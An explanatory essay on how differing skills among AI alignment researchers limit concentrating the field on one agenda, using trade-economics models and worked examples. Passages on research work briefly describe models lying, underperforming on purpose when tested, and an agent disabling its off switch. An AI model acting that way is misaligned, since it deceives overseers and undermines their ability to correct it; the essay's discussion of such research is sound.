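# How researchers' differing skills limit the concentration of AI alignment work

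## What does it mean to say that alignment researchers are not interchangeable?

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Used broadly, the term also includes closely related technical safety work, such as testing systems for dangerous behaviour, and sometimes governance work. Alignment researchers are spread across many agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own problem, methods and theory of how success would help.

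Four agendas show how widely alignment work varies. Interpretability researchers study the insides of trained neural networks to work out which structures produce which behaviour. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed reasoners, including what it means for a system to have a goal. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to help people judge AI output that is too difficult for them to check unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. AI governance concerns the laws, company rules and international agreements on how people build and use AI.

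A field's portfolio is the way it divides its people and money among agendas. Concentration means putting most of the people or money into the one or few agendas judged most valuable. This is appealing in a small field because, if one agenda looks better than the rest, everyone working on something else seems like they would be more useful there.

That reasoning treats researchers as fungible, or interchangeable, meaning that one could replace another on an agenda with no loss of output. Money is nearly fungible. *Quasi-Specific Factors*, a trade economics paper, treats capital as perfectly fungible in the long run but workers as having comparative advantages. A foundation can move a million dollars from agent foundations to interpretability in an afternoon, but the mathematician it was funding cannot become an interpretability researcher that quickly.

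Comparative advantage is easy to confuse with absolute advantage. Suppose Ana and Ben each work four hours at a bakery stall. In an hour, Ana can bake 12 loaves or ice 12 cakes, while Ben can bake 8 loaves or ice 2 cakes. Ana has an absolute advantage in both tasks because she is faster at each. But she gives up one iced cake for every loaf she bakes, while Ben gives up only a quarter of a cake. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in bread, and Ana has one in cakes. If the stall needs 32 loaves and Ben bakes them all, Ana can ice 48 cakes. If Ana bakes them because she is the better baker, she has time to ice only 16 cakes and Ben ices 8, for a total of 24, half as many.

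Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* makes the same point with apples and oranges. Even an unproductive person gives up less than a productive one to produce one of the two fruits, unless their outputs are in exactly the same ratio. If Ben could bake 6 loaves or ice 6 cakes, he would be half as good as Ana at both, and it would make no difference who did what.

### The argument in steps

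Applied to alignment, the argument runs as follows.

1. Different agendas need different skills.
2. Researchers hold those skills in different proportions.
3. Skills change slowly, compared with the speed at which a funder or a research leader can change priorities.
4. So a field that moves everyone to the agenda judged best puts some people on work where they produce much less than before, and wastes part of what they can do.
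5. So wherever that waste outweighs the gain, the best portfolio available includes work outside the top agenda. That part of its spread exists because of who is available, not because a funder chose it.

Diversity forced by supply is a convenient name for the spread in the last step.

The argument depends on researchers having skills in different proportions, not just on some being better than others. If one researcher is twice as productive as another on every agenda, neither has a comparative advantage, and their skills give no reason to assign one to interpretability and the other to agent foundations. There would be a reason if one were a mathematician who is excellent at proofs but poor at running experiments, and the other an engineer with the opposite strengths.

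Moving researchers to another area can be worthwhile even if it wastes some of their skills. A mathematician who would produce a tenth as much on interpretability would still contribute more there if a unit of interpretability progress is worth twenty times as much as a unit of progress in their current area.

Someone can accept all five steps and still think that one agenda is far better than the others. The argument depends on a ranking, since without one there would be no top agenda to move people to. People who are about equally good at two agendas should still usually work on the more valuable one, and so should many newcomers who have not yet specialised. Diversity forced by differences in skill is also not good in itself. A funder who could choose between today's researchers and an equal number who were just as good at every agenda would choose the versatile ones, and might then concentrate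 them heavily.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists usually trace comparative advantage to trade theory. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo imagined England trading cloth for Portuguese wine. The cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while the wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both goods, but it still gains by making wine and buying its cloth from England, because the resources it puts into wine get it more cloth than they could produce directly.

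On the textbook reading, if each country makes one lot of each good, England uses 220 men for a year and Portugal 170, or 390 in total. If England instead makes both lots of cloth and Portugal both lots of wine, they use 200 and 160, or 360 in total, so the same goods take thirty fewer years of labour.

Ricardo assumed that capital and people do not readily leave their home country. Later retellings often drop this condition, though it is the one closest to the alignment case. He said that consumers in both countries would gain if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both the wine and the cloth there, which is what would happen if resources could move freely. In his account they stay home partly because owners fear for property out of their sight and partly because they dislike living under a strange government. In alignment, the corresponding obstacle is the years of training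 needed to move from one agenda to another, and the argument weakens to the extent that researchers can overcome it.

Ricardo's credit for the idea is disputed. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that economists have misread the four numbers since the nineteenth century. On his account, Ricardo meant them only to show that the labour spent on goods from different countries does not determine the rate at which they exchange, and he used the same rule for specialisation as Adam Smith rather than stating a new law. This dispute is about the history of the idea, and the arithmetic of specialisation is sound either way.

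The step from countries to people came with the economist A. D. Roy's 1951 article "Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings". Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, a set of lectures at MIT, credits Roy with the first formal treatment of people sorting themselves into occupations by comparative advantage. Roy's workers choose between fishing and hunting rabbits, and his question, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put it, was whether the people best suited to fishing will choose to fish. Roy wrote without mathematical notation. In the version that economists now teach, the logarithm of a person's wage in an occupation is μ + ε, where μ is the going rate in that occupation and ε is the person's own skill at it. A person who wants the higher wage fishes when

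ε(fishing) − ε(hunting) ≥ μ(hunting) − μ(fishing).

The left side is the person's comparative advantage in fishing, and the right side is how much better hunting pays in general. Absolute skill does not appear on its own, so even the best fisherman in the village will hunt if he is a good enough hunter.

Autor lists three things that determine who does what in this model: how skills are distributed, how the available technology turns skill into pay, and how strongly the skills go together in the population. The last may matter most for alignment. Suppose that fishing and hunting skill varied equally from person to person and both depended entirely on one general talent, so that they always went together. The left side of the inequality would then be zero for everybody, and the whole village would concentrate in whichever occupation paid more. The weaker the link between the skills, the more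 people stay in the occupation that pays less in general, because it pays *them* more.

Because people have already sorted themselves into occupations, comparing average earnings in hunting and fishing does not show how good the hunters would have been at fishing. Similarly, the output of current interpretability researchers is a poor guide to what agent foundations researchers would produce if they moved to interpretability, since the current group is full of people who expected to be good at it.

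Roy's villagers have wages to guide them, but people who choose work for the good it does mostly lack such a signal. A third body of writing tried to fill this gap. It grew up in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and in particular at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that Benjamin Todd co-founded. In a talk to that community, *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017) argued that coordinating with others makes specialisation more important. He was later the primary author of 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, which Effective Altruism Concepts dates to 2018.

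In the article's main example, Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 and 4. If outreach has room for both, both should go there, for a total of 11, and comparative advantage is irrelevant. But if each role has room for only one useful person, the best arrangement puts Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, for a total of 8, compared with 6 for the reverse. Dave ends up in research even though Carlie is better at it and he would have more impact in outreach if he could ignore her.

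Dave is four times as productive in outreach as in research, and Carlie is three and a half times as productive. By the economist's test, which compares these ratios, Dave's comparative advantage lies in outreach. 80,000 Hours concludes that it lies in research, because it defines comparative advantage as the job in which a person has the highest impact once coordination is possible. When posts are limited and each takes one whole person, the right comparison is the difference in output. Moving Carlie from outreach to research loses 5 units, while moving Dave loses 3. Ratios were the right test at the bakery stall because Ana and Ben could divide their hours and the stall needed a set number of loaves. A research director with one vacancy on each of two agendas is in a situation closer to that of Carlie and Dave.

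The same article also shows that skill differences are not the only reason for people to spread out. Suppose Carlie and Dave each have an ability of 2 in research and 7 in outreach, and a second person in a role still adds nothing. They should split up, because one person in each role produces a total of 9, while two in outreach produce only 7. So a field's coverage of many agendas does not by itself show that researchers' differing skills forced it to spread out. The best agenda may already be well staffed, or nobody may be sure which is best.

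Todd had used this kind of reasoning himself. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, he and a colleague called Matt were each considering either running the organisation or taking a well-paid job and donating to it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the higher earner, which helped them decide. Most choices are harder, because comparative advantage takes more information to work out than personal fit. To judge how well a role suits them, people need only know how they compare with others in that line of work. To find their comparative advantage, they also need to know how well everyone else in the community would do in every role open to them. The article therefore suggests that people start with the job in which they would do the most good on their own, and adjust if they learn something about other people's alternatives.

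*Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same year, applied the idea across causes. In its example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy, but she cares most about animal suffering. Bettina, an economist and former farm-animal activist, has come to think that AI matters more. The post recommends that each work on the other's priority, because both would be far more productive. It considers the objections that people do poor work on problems they don't believe in and that nobody makes such trades in practice. It gives more weight to the second, and suggests that people may decline to cooperate because they expect others to decline too.

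Both objections matter for alignment, where researchers disagree sharply about which agendas have any chance of working. An engineer may have every skill that scalable oversight needs but refuse to work on it because she thinks it will fail. Her refusal limits the work the field can take on, just as a lack of ability would, but a training course would not change her mind.

### What decides how much the argument matters

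How much skill differences should affect funding decisions depends on their size. If an agent foundations researcher who moves to interpretability soon produces nine-tenths of what an incumbent does, a funder can largely ignore skill differences and rank agendas on their merits. If the figure is one-tenth, that ranking alone is a bad guide to who should work on what. The relevant comparison is with what the same person produces now, so even a large drop matters little for someone whose current work is making no progress.

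The other question is how quickly supply can change as researchers retrain or new people arrive. A comment under *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives an example in which C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research, but takes an operations job because operations is the current priority. Then E joins, who is better at operations than C. C would now find it hard to go back to research, so people are in the wrong jobs. A reply points out that the shortages had already shifted from web developers to AI strategy researchers to operations staff, and that nobody can predict them precisely, which favours people flexible enough to fill whatever gap comes next.

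How much a skill gap matters also depends on how long it takes to close. A gap that takes a year to close constrains this year's grants but barely constrains a ten-year plan. If the gap takes a decade to close and the important work has to be done within five years, there is little to allocate beyond the people already in the field and the skills they already have.

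## When does comparative advantage make full concentration a mistake?

Suppose a funder has decided that agenda A is better than agenda B. Researcher i produces p(i,A) units of useful work a year on A and p(i,B) on B, and a unit of A is worth v units of B. Suppose also that returns are constant, so that the hundredth unit of A is worth as much as the first. Researcher i then belongs on A only if

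v × p(i,A) > p(i,B).

Dividing both sides by p(i,A) gives the researcher's threshold, p(i,B)/p(i,A), which is the amount of B that this person gives up for each unit of A. The researcher should work on A only when v is above this threshold. Putting everyone on A is right only when v is above every researcher's threshold, including that of the person least suited to A.

Here are four invented researchers.

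| Researcher | Output on A | Output on B | Belongs on A when v is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Generalist | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Mathematician | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Philosopher | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose v is 3, so a unit of A is worth three units of B. If all four work on A, they produce 21 units of it, worth 63 units of B. If the mathematician and the philosopher stay on B, they produce 14 units of B while the other two produce 18 units of A, worth 54, for a total of 68. Moving everyone to A would therefore reduce the field's output by about 7%, even though the funder was right that A is the better agenda by a factor of three.

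Full concentration loses more when the agendas are closer in value. At v = 1, it yields 21 and the split yields 32. At v = 4, the yields are 84 and 86, so the choice hardly matters. When v is between 4.5 and 5, the mathematician should move and the philosopher should stay. Above 5, full concentration is best. At v = 6, for example, it yields 126 and the split yields 122.

So skill gaps matter only relative to the gap in value between the agendas. One commenter under *Comparative advantage in the talent market* works on biological risks because of comparative advantage, despite thinking that AI is the bigger danger. The commenter thinks a small difference is enough to change the choice between those two causes. But for people who believe that protecting the far future is hugely more valuable than improving animal welfare, differences in skill are unlikely to outweigh the difference in value.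 In the model, their v might be in the thousands. Some alignment researchers see an equally large gap in value between their own agenda and those of other researchers.

In 80,000 Hours' example, comparative advantage did not matter while outreach had room for both Carlie and Dave. Likewise, a funder can place the mathematician using only v and her two outputs, without knowing anything about the engineer. But the spread across agendas still comes from differences between people. If all four had the mathematician's threshold of 4.5, they would all belong on A when v is above 4.5 and on B when it is below.

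### When the best agenda fills up

Returns usually diminish, because people take the most valuable opportunities first. In the model, v then falls as researchers move to A.

Suppose that the first ten units of A are worth 3 each and any further units are worth 0.4 each. The engineer can supply the first ten alone. The generalist's eight units would then be worth 3.2 in total, less than the 4 she produces on B, so she should join the mathematician and the philosopher there. That arrangement yields 48, compared with 34.4 if everyone works on A. If the engineer leaves the field, the generalist should switch to A, where her work would then be worth 24.

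Because of comparative advantage, the generalist's best place now depends on who else is available. If v falls gradually and people can divide their time, the engineer should move to A first, because he gives up only a tenth of a unit of B for each unit of A. The generalist should go next, then the mathematician, and the philosopher last.

Someone has to know all these outputs to get the order right. A commenter on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* credits the post with observing that organisations, unlike individuals, know the pool of available workers. Researchers deciding alone also have to guess whether others will respond to their choices. When each role has room for only one useful person, Carlie should do outreach only if Dave takes the research post. 80,000 Hours points out that if Dave will do outreach regardless, Carlie does more good in research,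 where she produces 2 units instead of none.

The same article suggests that diminishing returns may matter less in large populations, since one more person changes little. A single researcher joining an agenda with hundreds of people can treat v as fixed, but a funder moving fifty people has to account for changes in v. On a small agenda, even two or three people might change it.

The case for concentration is stronger when work has increasing returns. In an example from the article's appendix, Carlie can produce 2 units of research or 7 of outreach, and Dave can produce 1 or 3. The total value is the square of their combined research plus the square of their combined outreach. If both do outreach, the total is 100, but if Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, it is 50. An agenda that achieves little until it has a large team would also have increasing returns, and a funder might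 be right to send it people who looked more useful elsewhere.

### How long a move takes to pay off

So far everyone can change agendas overnight. Now suppose that the move costs a year of output, and let v be 6, high enough that full concentration would win if moving were free. The mathematician produces 9 units a year if she stays on B. On A she would produce 2 units worth 6 each, or 12 a year, but only after the lost year. Over T years, the two choices are equal when

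12(T − 1) = 9T,

so T = 4. For the philosopher the equation is 6(T − 1) = 5T, and T = 6. Someone who expects research to matter for only three more years should leave both of them on B, even though both would eventually do more good on A.

If a move costs L years of output, it breaks even after

T = L × v × p(i,A) / (v × p(i,A) − p(i,B)).

The denominator is the yearly gain from having moved. It is close to zero when v is just above the researcher's threshold, so the wait can be very long. The results below are for L = 1.

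| Value of v | Mathematician breaks even after | Philosopher breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 6 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 8 | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 2 years |

The formula also gives the v needed for a given amount of time left. Each threshold in the first table rises by a factor of T/(T − L). If one year is lost, the thresholds of 4.5 and 5 become 5 and about 5.6 with ten years left, and 9 and 10 with two years left. With one year left, no value of v is high enough.

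Some people in the field do plan on horizons this short. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from the funder Coefficient Giving, says many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. These are reported opinions, and human alignment research might still matter after automation. But people who expect automation this soon, and think human research will stop mattering then, should be reluctant to retrain anyone.

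A skill can also lose its value before the field runs out of time. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of that work. If a mathematician retrains to run experiments and needs four years to make up for the work lost to retraining, the demand could be gone by then.

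The lost year is an assumption, though researchers have measured losses of this kind in other sciences. It also applies only to people who already have relevant expertise. A student who would need a year of training for either agenda loses no extra time by choosing A, so a short horizon is no reason for that student to prefer B.

The time lost in switching favours whatever arrangement already exists, whether or not it is diverse. Suppose v is 3 and the mathematician is already on A because a funder once moved everyone there. She produces 6 a year and would produce 9 on B. If going back also takes a year in which she produces nothing, she needs three years, including that one, to match what she would have produced on A. With only two years left, she should stay on A.

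### Moving money instead of people

A funder can end a mathematician's grant and give the money to an interpretability researcher, so it does not have to retrain the mathematician.

At v = 3, the mathematician's work on B is worth 9. An outsider on the same salary who produces more than 3 units on A would be worth more, so the funder should still concentrate on A. That bar is low, since the engineer produces 10 units on A and even the mathematician, working outside her field, would produce 2. An outsider would need to produce only 1⅔ units on A to justify taking the philosopher's grant. The four-researcher example made full concentration look wasteful because the funder could choose only among those four people.

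Ricardo's argument from comparative advantage assumed that capital and labour stay in their own countries. The alignment version needs a similar assumption, that the funder cannot hire, supervise or train suitable people for A in time. If the funder can, the differences between current researchers explain why those researchers should not all move to A, but not why the funder should keep funding B.

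Whether the funder can get such people depends on what the field is short of. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, explained the difference between a limit on money and a limit on people with one equation. He was discussing American subsidies for private research. Let E be spending on research, N the number of scientists and engineers, and w their average wage. If they are the only input,

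E = N × w.

Research spending can rise because there are more researchers or because the same researchers earn more. In Romer's simple case, the number of researchers is fixed, so the whole subsidy goes into wages. A firm with a grant can hire more people only by taking them from other firms. Romer also calculated that adding 1% of American GDP to research spending, then about $100 billion a year, would require about 500,000 more workers, at $200,000 to hire and equip each one.

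Romer treated the fixed supply as a simplification, but he took it seriously because students could not easily learn what scientists earned. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none gave the distribution of its graduates' salaries.

Likewise, one alignment foundation can usually staff agenda A by outbidding its neighbours, but if it takes the engineer from another alignment organisation, the field gains nothing on A. An engineer hired from a rival safety team may give up work as valuable to alignment as the work he takes on. The field needs people who would otherwise do something less useful to it, such as an engineer at an advertising company. 80,000 Hours accordingly advises people considering a job to ask what the other candidates would do if turned down.

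The article also suggests asking an organisation how large a yearly donation it would accept in place of a particular person's work. Organisations can only guess at the figure, but it helps show whether they are limited by money or by people. If the figure is close to the cost of a replacement, money can buy similar work. If it is many times that cost, the organisation is probably short of people.

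Many people are trying to enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations had written about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But many of those who get in are still junior, and the review finds a shortage of senior researchers to mentor them. MATS Research's interviewees described the same shortage. Even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality falls, so organisations look for people who need very little supervision.

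The time spent supervising an outsider can make hiring one a mistake. Suppose a newcomer produces 4 units a year on A but takes up a fifth of the engineer's time. The engineer's output falls by 2 units, so the hire adds only 2. At v = 3 that is worth 6, less than the 9 the mathematician's grant was producing. A newcomer who produced 4 units without supervision would add 12, and would have been a better use of the money than the grant.

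Some kinds of work are also easier to hire for than others. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, while programme managers usually need to know it already. AI companies can also find outsiders among their own staff. MATS Research found that they rely heavily on their own engineers to build safety measures into products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. A company may well be able to concentrate on that kind of work without retraining any mathematicians.

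Newcomers also differ in ability. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* notes that talent is often heavy-tailed, with top performers considerably more productive than their peers. If the engineer in the example, who produces 10 units, is one of those top performers, a typical hire might produce only 1 or 2 and fall short of the bar of 3.

### When money is not the constraint

The objection depends on the funder having to end the mathematician's grant to hire the outsider. A funder with unspent money can pay for both, and ending the grant would only save money that the funder was not going to use. If the outsider produces 4 units on A without supervision, and the mathematician stays on B, their combined work is worth 12 + 9 = 21.

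Parts of the field may be close to this situation. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from its main funding partner to AI grants in 2026. It also said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. This was an appeal for applicants, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to stress the shortage. Some readers challenged the claim, and one named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The reply was that some groups could use more money productively, but not well enough to beat other grants, and that others were waiting for staff to assess them.

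Another reader estimated that there were about 1,400 full-time safety workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and didn't think this looked like a shortage of grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the estimate of workers was probably too low, and that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working in the field if they had funding.

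If grantmakers' time is the scarce resource, the funder has to compare the hours each option takes. According to the same post, finding a founder and helping to start a new project takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewing grants. Renewing the mathematician's grant might take an afternoon, while finding a good outsider for A might take weeks. Saving that time is a practical reason to leave her on B, but it is unrelated to her talent for mathematics.

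Money may become tight again, or much more plentiful. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the giving pledge of Anthropic's seven founders at $112 billion, based on the IPO price. Only some of that is likely to go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how badly safety funding would suffer if the leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted would have put the chance of this above 10%. After such a crash, funders might again have to choose between the mathematician's grant and the outsider's salary.

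### Three different reasons to spread out

Researchers may work on B because their skills suit it, because A has enough people, or because nobody is sure that A is better. The second reason is enough to divide people with identical skills between the agendas, as it did in one version of the Carlie and Dave example. If the first ten units of A are worth 3 each and later units are worth 0.4 each, two of four identical generalists should work on B.

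Differences in skill also affected where the four original researchers should work. The generalist moved to B because the engineer had already done the most valuable work on A. The mathematician and the philosopher belonged on B even when A still had plenty of valuable work left. If the field found a way to use twice as much good work on A, only the generalist should return to A.

If returns are constant, a funder who is uncertain about v and wants the highest expected output should assign researchers using its average value. For example, if v is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the assignments should be the same as if v were known to be 3. Uncertainty becomes a reason to spread researchers across A and B when, for example, work on B could reveal something that changes the funder's mind. Unlike comparative advantage, that reason would apply even if the researchers were identical, and better evidence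 about A would weaken it without changing anyone's skills.

The distinction affects what a funder should do. If researchers were more versatile, the first reason for keeping people on B would disappear, but the field might still need to cover several agendas for the other two reasons.

### Teams, motivation and errors in v

The model adds up each person's output as if they worked alone, but people on a team can change how much their colleagues produce. Suppose the mathematician would produce only 2 units on A but would raise the engineer's output there from 10 to 11.5. At v = 3, moving her to A would then add 10.5, more than the 9 she produces on B. But if her leaving B also cuts the philosopher's output there from 5 to 3, the move is a loss again. A funder who looks only at individual track records would miss both effects.

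Motivation can change the outputs too. If the mathematician thinks A is hopeless and produces 1.5 units there instead of 2, her threshold rises from 4.5 to 6. The commenter on biological risk, under *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, had worked in public health and struggled with motivation despite finding the work valuable in itself. The commenter distinguishes between learning to like a kind of task and talking oneself into believing that a cause matters more. Learning to like a task seems much safer, because people who train themselves to believe what is convenient may reason worse about other things. A researcher might therefore adapt more easily to a new role on an agenda she believes in than to a familiar role on one she doubts.

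Nobody can measure v directly, so the funder will get it wrong. The engineer and the generalist should be on A for any v above 0.5, so only a very large error would misplace them. A smaller error could misplace the mathematician and the philosopher. If the funder thinks v is 6 when it is 3, putting them on A loses 5 units a year. If the funder thinks v is 3 when it is 6, leaving them on B loses 4 units a year.

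These losses are similar if we ignore the output lost in switching. Moving the two researchers by mistake also loses the 14 units they would have produced on B in the first year, and they lose more time if they move back. Leaving them on B by mistake loses 4 units a year until the funder corrects it. When v might be on either side of their thresholds, it makes sense to wait for better evidence before moving them.

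Leaving the two on B can still lose a lot of value if v is enormous, but never more than a seventh of the total, because they would contribute only 3 of the 21 units that the four would produce on A. Moving everyone to A loses about a third of the total if the agendas turn out to be equally valuable, and more if B is better.

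## What skills do the agendas need, and who has them?

The mathematician in the four-researcher example produced 9 units a year on one agenda and 2 on the other. We don't have such figures for real researchers, but the work people do on each agenda gives some idea of how large the gaps might be.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of papers and blog posts into about 70 agendas. Most need people who can run experiments on AI models. A few need people who can prove theorems, and some need people who can work out what a vague idea such as "goal" should mean. The review leaves out governance, which needs people who know how governments work.

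### What the work involves

An interpretability researcher might want to know whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is lying. She collects questions that the model answers honestly and others where she has prompted it to lie, records the network's internal activity each time, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Then she tries the probe on a different kind of lie. If it fails, she has to find out whether it learned something irrelevant, such as the length of the answers, or her code has a bug. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, describes an agenda whose researchers use quick tools like this on specific safety problems instead of trying to map everything a network does.

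People who evaluate models do similar work from the outside. To check whether a model underperforms on purpose when it recognises a test, they might give it the same tasks with and without hints that it is being tested, and compare the scores. Someone good at one of these jobs can probably learn the other fairly quickly, since both consist largely of designing experiments, writing code and debugging it.

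Proving theorems is very different. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, works on an agenda called heuristic explanations, and one of its tasks is to estimate a neural network's average output from the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. The obvious alternative is sampling, which means feeding in many random inputs and averaging the results. A network with a single unit shows the difference. Suppose its output is

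f(x) = max(0, w·x),

where w is the list of weights and each input in x is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The average output is then exactly

|w| / √(2π),

where |w| is the length of w. With weights of 3 and 4, |w| is 5 and the average is about 1.99. Someone who relied on sampling would need about 85,000 random inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

This formula stops working in a larger network, because each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs and are no longer independent or normally distributed. The researcher has to find an approximation and show that it is good enough. ARC conjectures that for any network architecture, some method that works from the weights does at least as well on average as sampling. This matters for safety because catastrophic behaviour may be very rare. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion,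 a million samples will almost certainly miss it. ARC hopes to estimate such risks from the weights and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Two other agendas depend on proofs. The learning-theoretic agenda aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, both human and AI. Arb Research lists bounds on regret among the agenda's results. Regret is how much worse an agent does than it would have done with the best available strategy. Researchers working on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety method would succeed given enough training time, network capacity and good human data. For a debate between two models, they might try to prove that the honest one can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent.

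Agent foundations and corrigibility often require conceptual work before there is anything to prove. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, called an essay about the field "not really math, not really science". A corrigible AI system, for example, would let people correct it or switch it off. If an agent prefers to stay on, it has a reason to disable the off switch, and if it prefers to be off, it has a reason to alarm people into pressing it. Making the agent exactly indifferent is a fragile solution, because a slight improvement to either option would give it a preference again. One proposal on Arb Research's list relies instead on preference gaps, where the agent has no preference between two options and still has none after one of them improves slightly. Mathematicians can partly answer whether such an agent could do useful work, but somebody first had to notice that a preference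 gap differs from indifference.

A typical governance task might be to draft a rule that makes AI companies report serious accidents. The drafter needs to know which agency could enforce it, whether that agency can already demand the information or needs a new law, and which legislators might support one. Without this knowledge, even an expert on neural networks could draft a rule that no agency has the power to apply. In 2025, research at the Centre for the Governance of AI covered regulatory design of this kind, along with the governance of AI agents and the economic effects of AI (GovAI, 2025).

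### What employers want

MATS Research has twice asked people in the field which skills they are short of. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of 2024. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours. They promised the interviewees anonymity and reported what they took to be the consensus, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees held any particular view. They left governance organisations out of the analysis because they were not confident they had enough data.

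Some of the 23 interviews from the last quarter of 2025 covered governance, but more covered technical work. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed them. MATS Research chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS also has a stake in the answers, since it supplies researchers to employers like these. The two studies are useful for learning how people who hire think about skills, but neither measures how much anyone produces.

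yams and colleagues divide researchers into three types. Connectors are original thinkers who link theory with experiments and choose what to work on using their own picture of the problem. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are among the examples. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to do research, but are most useful as managers and communicators who make other people more productive.

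These types describe how people work, and don't match the agendas neatly. Most Connectors can also design and run experiments, and a mathematician could work much like an Iterator by trying one small proof after another. The 2024 interviews are little help in judging the demand for mathematicians, because yams and colleagues defined technical safety in a way that favoured theory with a strong basis in experiments, and saw few jobs for people doing other kinds of theory.

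Demand in 2024 depended on the kind of organisation. Organisation size is measured here in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time staff.

| Kind of organisation | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations under 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
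| Technical organisations of 10–30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had long lists of experiments waiting for someone to run them. Small organisations usually had one founder with a distinctive idea, who needed people to test it and had little use for another founder's ideas. Organisations started to need managers as they approached 20 people. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did.

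yams summed up the demand in a comment: many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that management was the most important role the team was hiring for, and that one of its main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. An organisation can therefore need far more Iterators than managers and still lose more by failing to hire a manager.

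Another commenter, whose objection was more serious, suggested that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector who starts a new agenda may be very valuable without filling a vacancy at any existing organisation. yams answered that the study had deliberately said little about founding new organisations. So the low demand for Connectors is good evidence about the 2024 job market but weak evidence about whether the field needed more new ideas.

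The types also complicate the argument against concentration. yams thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working together on interpretability would achieve more than 30 Iterators would. If this opinion is even roughly right, a field could put everyone on one agenda and still use people with very different strengths. Skill differences force a field to spread across agendas only when the favoured agenda has no useful role for some of the field's people. A talented manager can probably find a useful role on almost any agenda, but someone who can only prove theorems may not.

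By late 2025, technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators. Most of those MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too, especially in governance. One of the people behind the later study said that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. His impression was that the types still made sense, but that the companies increasingly wanted someone between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least an Iterator with exceptional research taste.

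Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. MATS Research thinks it may be the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. How well it transfers to other agendas is unclear. A good interpretability researcher may have a general sense of what makes a project worthwhile, or may only recognize the kinds of interpretability project that fail, having seen hundreds of them.

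### Research and production at AI companies

Even one company's safety staff may not be interchangeable. MATS Research distinguishes between people who investigate new safety ideas and people who build those ideas into products. If a researcher finds a training method that makes a model produce fewer harmful answers, someone has to make sure that the model still follows instructions, writes good code and gets its facts right before the company can use the method. This work requires years of software engineering experience and, according to MATS Research, outsiders cannot study it at all.

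Counting the field's experimenters as one pool can mislead, because a researcher who runs excellent experiments in a small codebase may struggle in a company's enormous one. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that nearly all roles at the large companies demanded very strong software skills, and that many developers risked being overwhelmed by the code. The 2025 interviewees also wanted people who could learn existing systems quickly, coordinate across teams, and judge whether code has to last an afternoon or several years.

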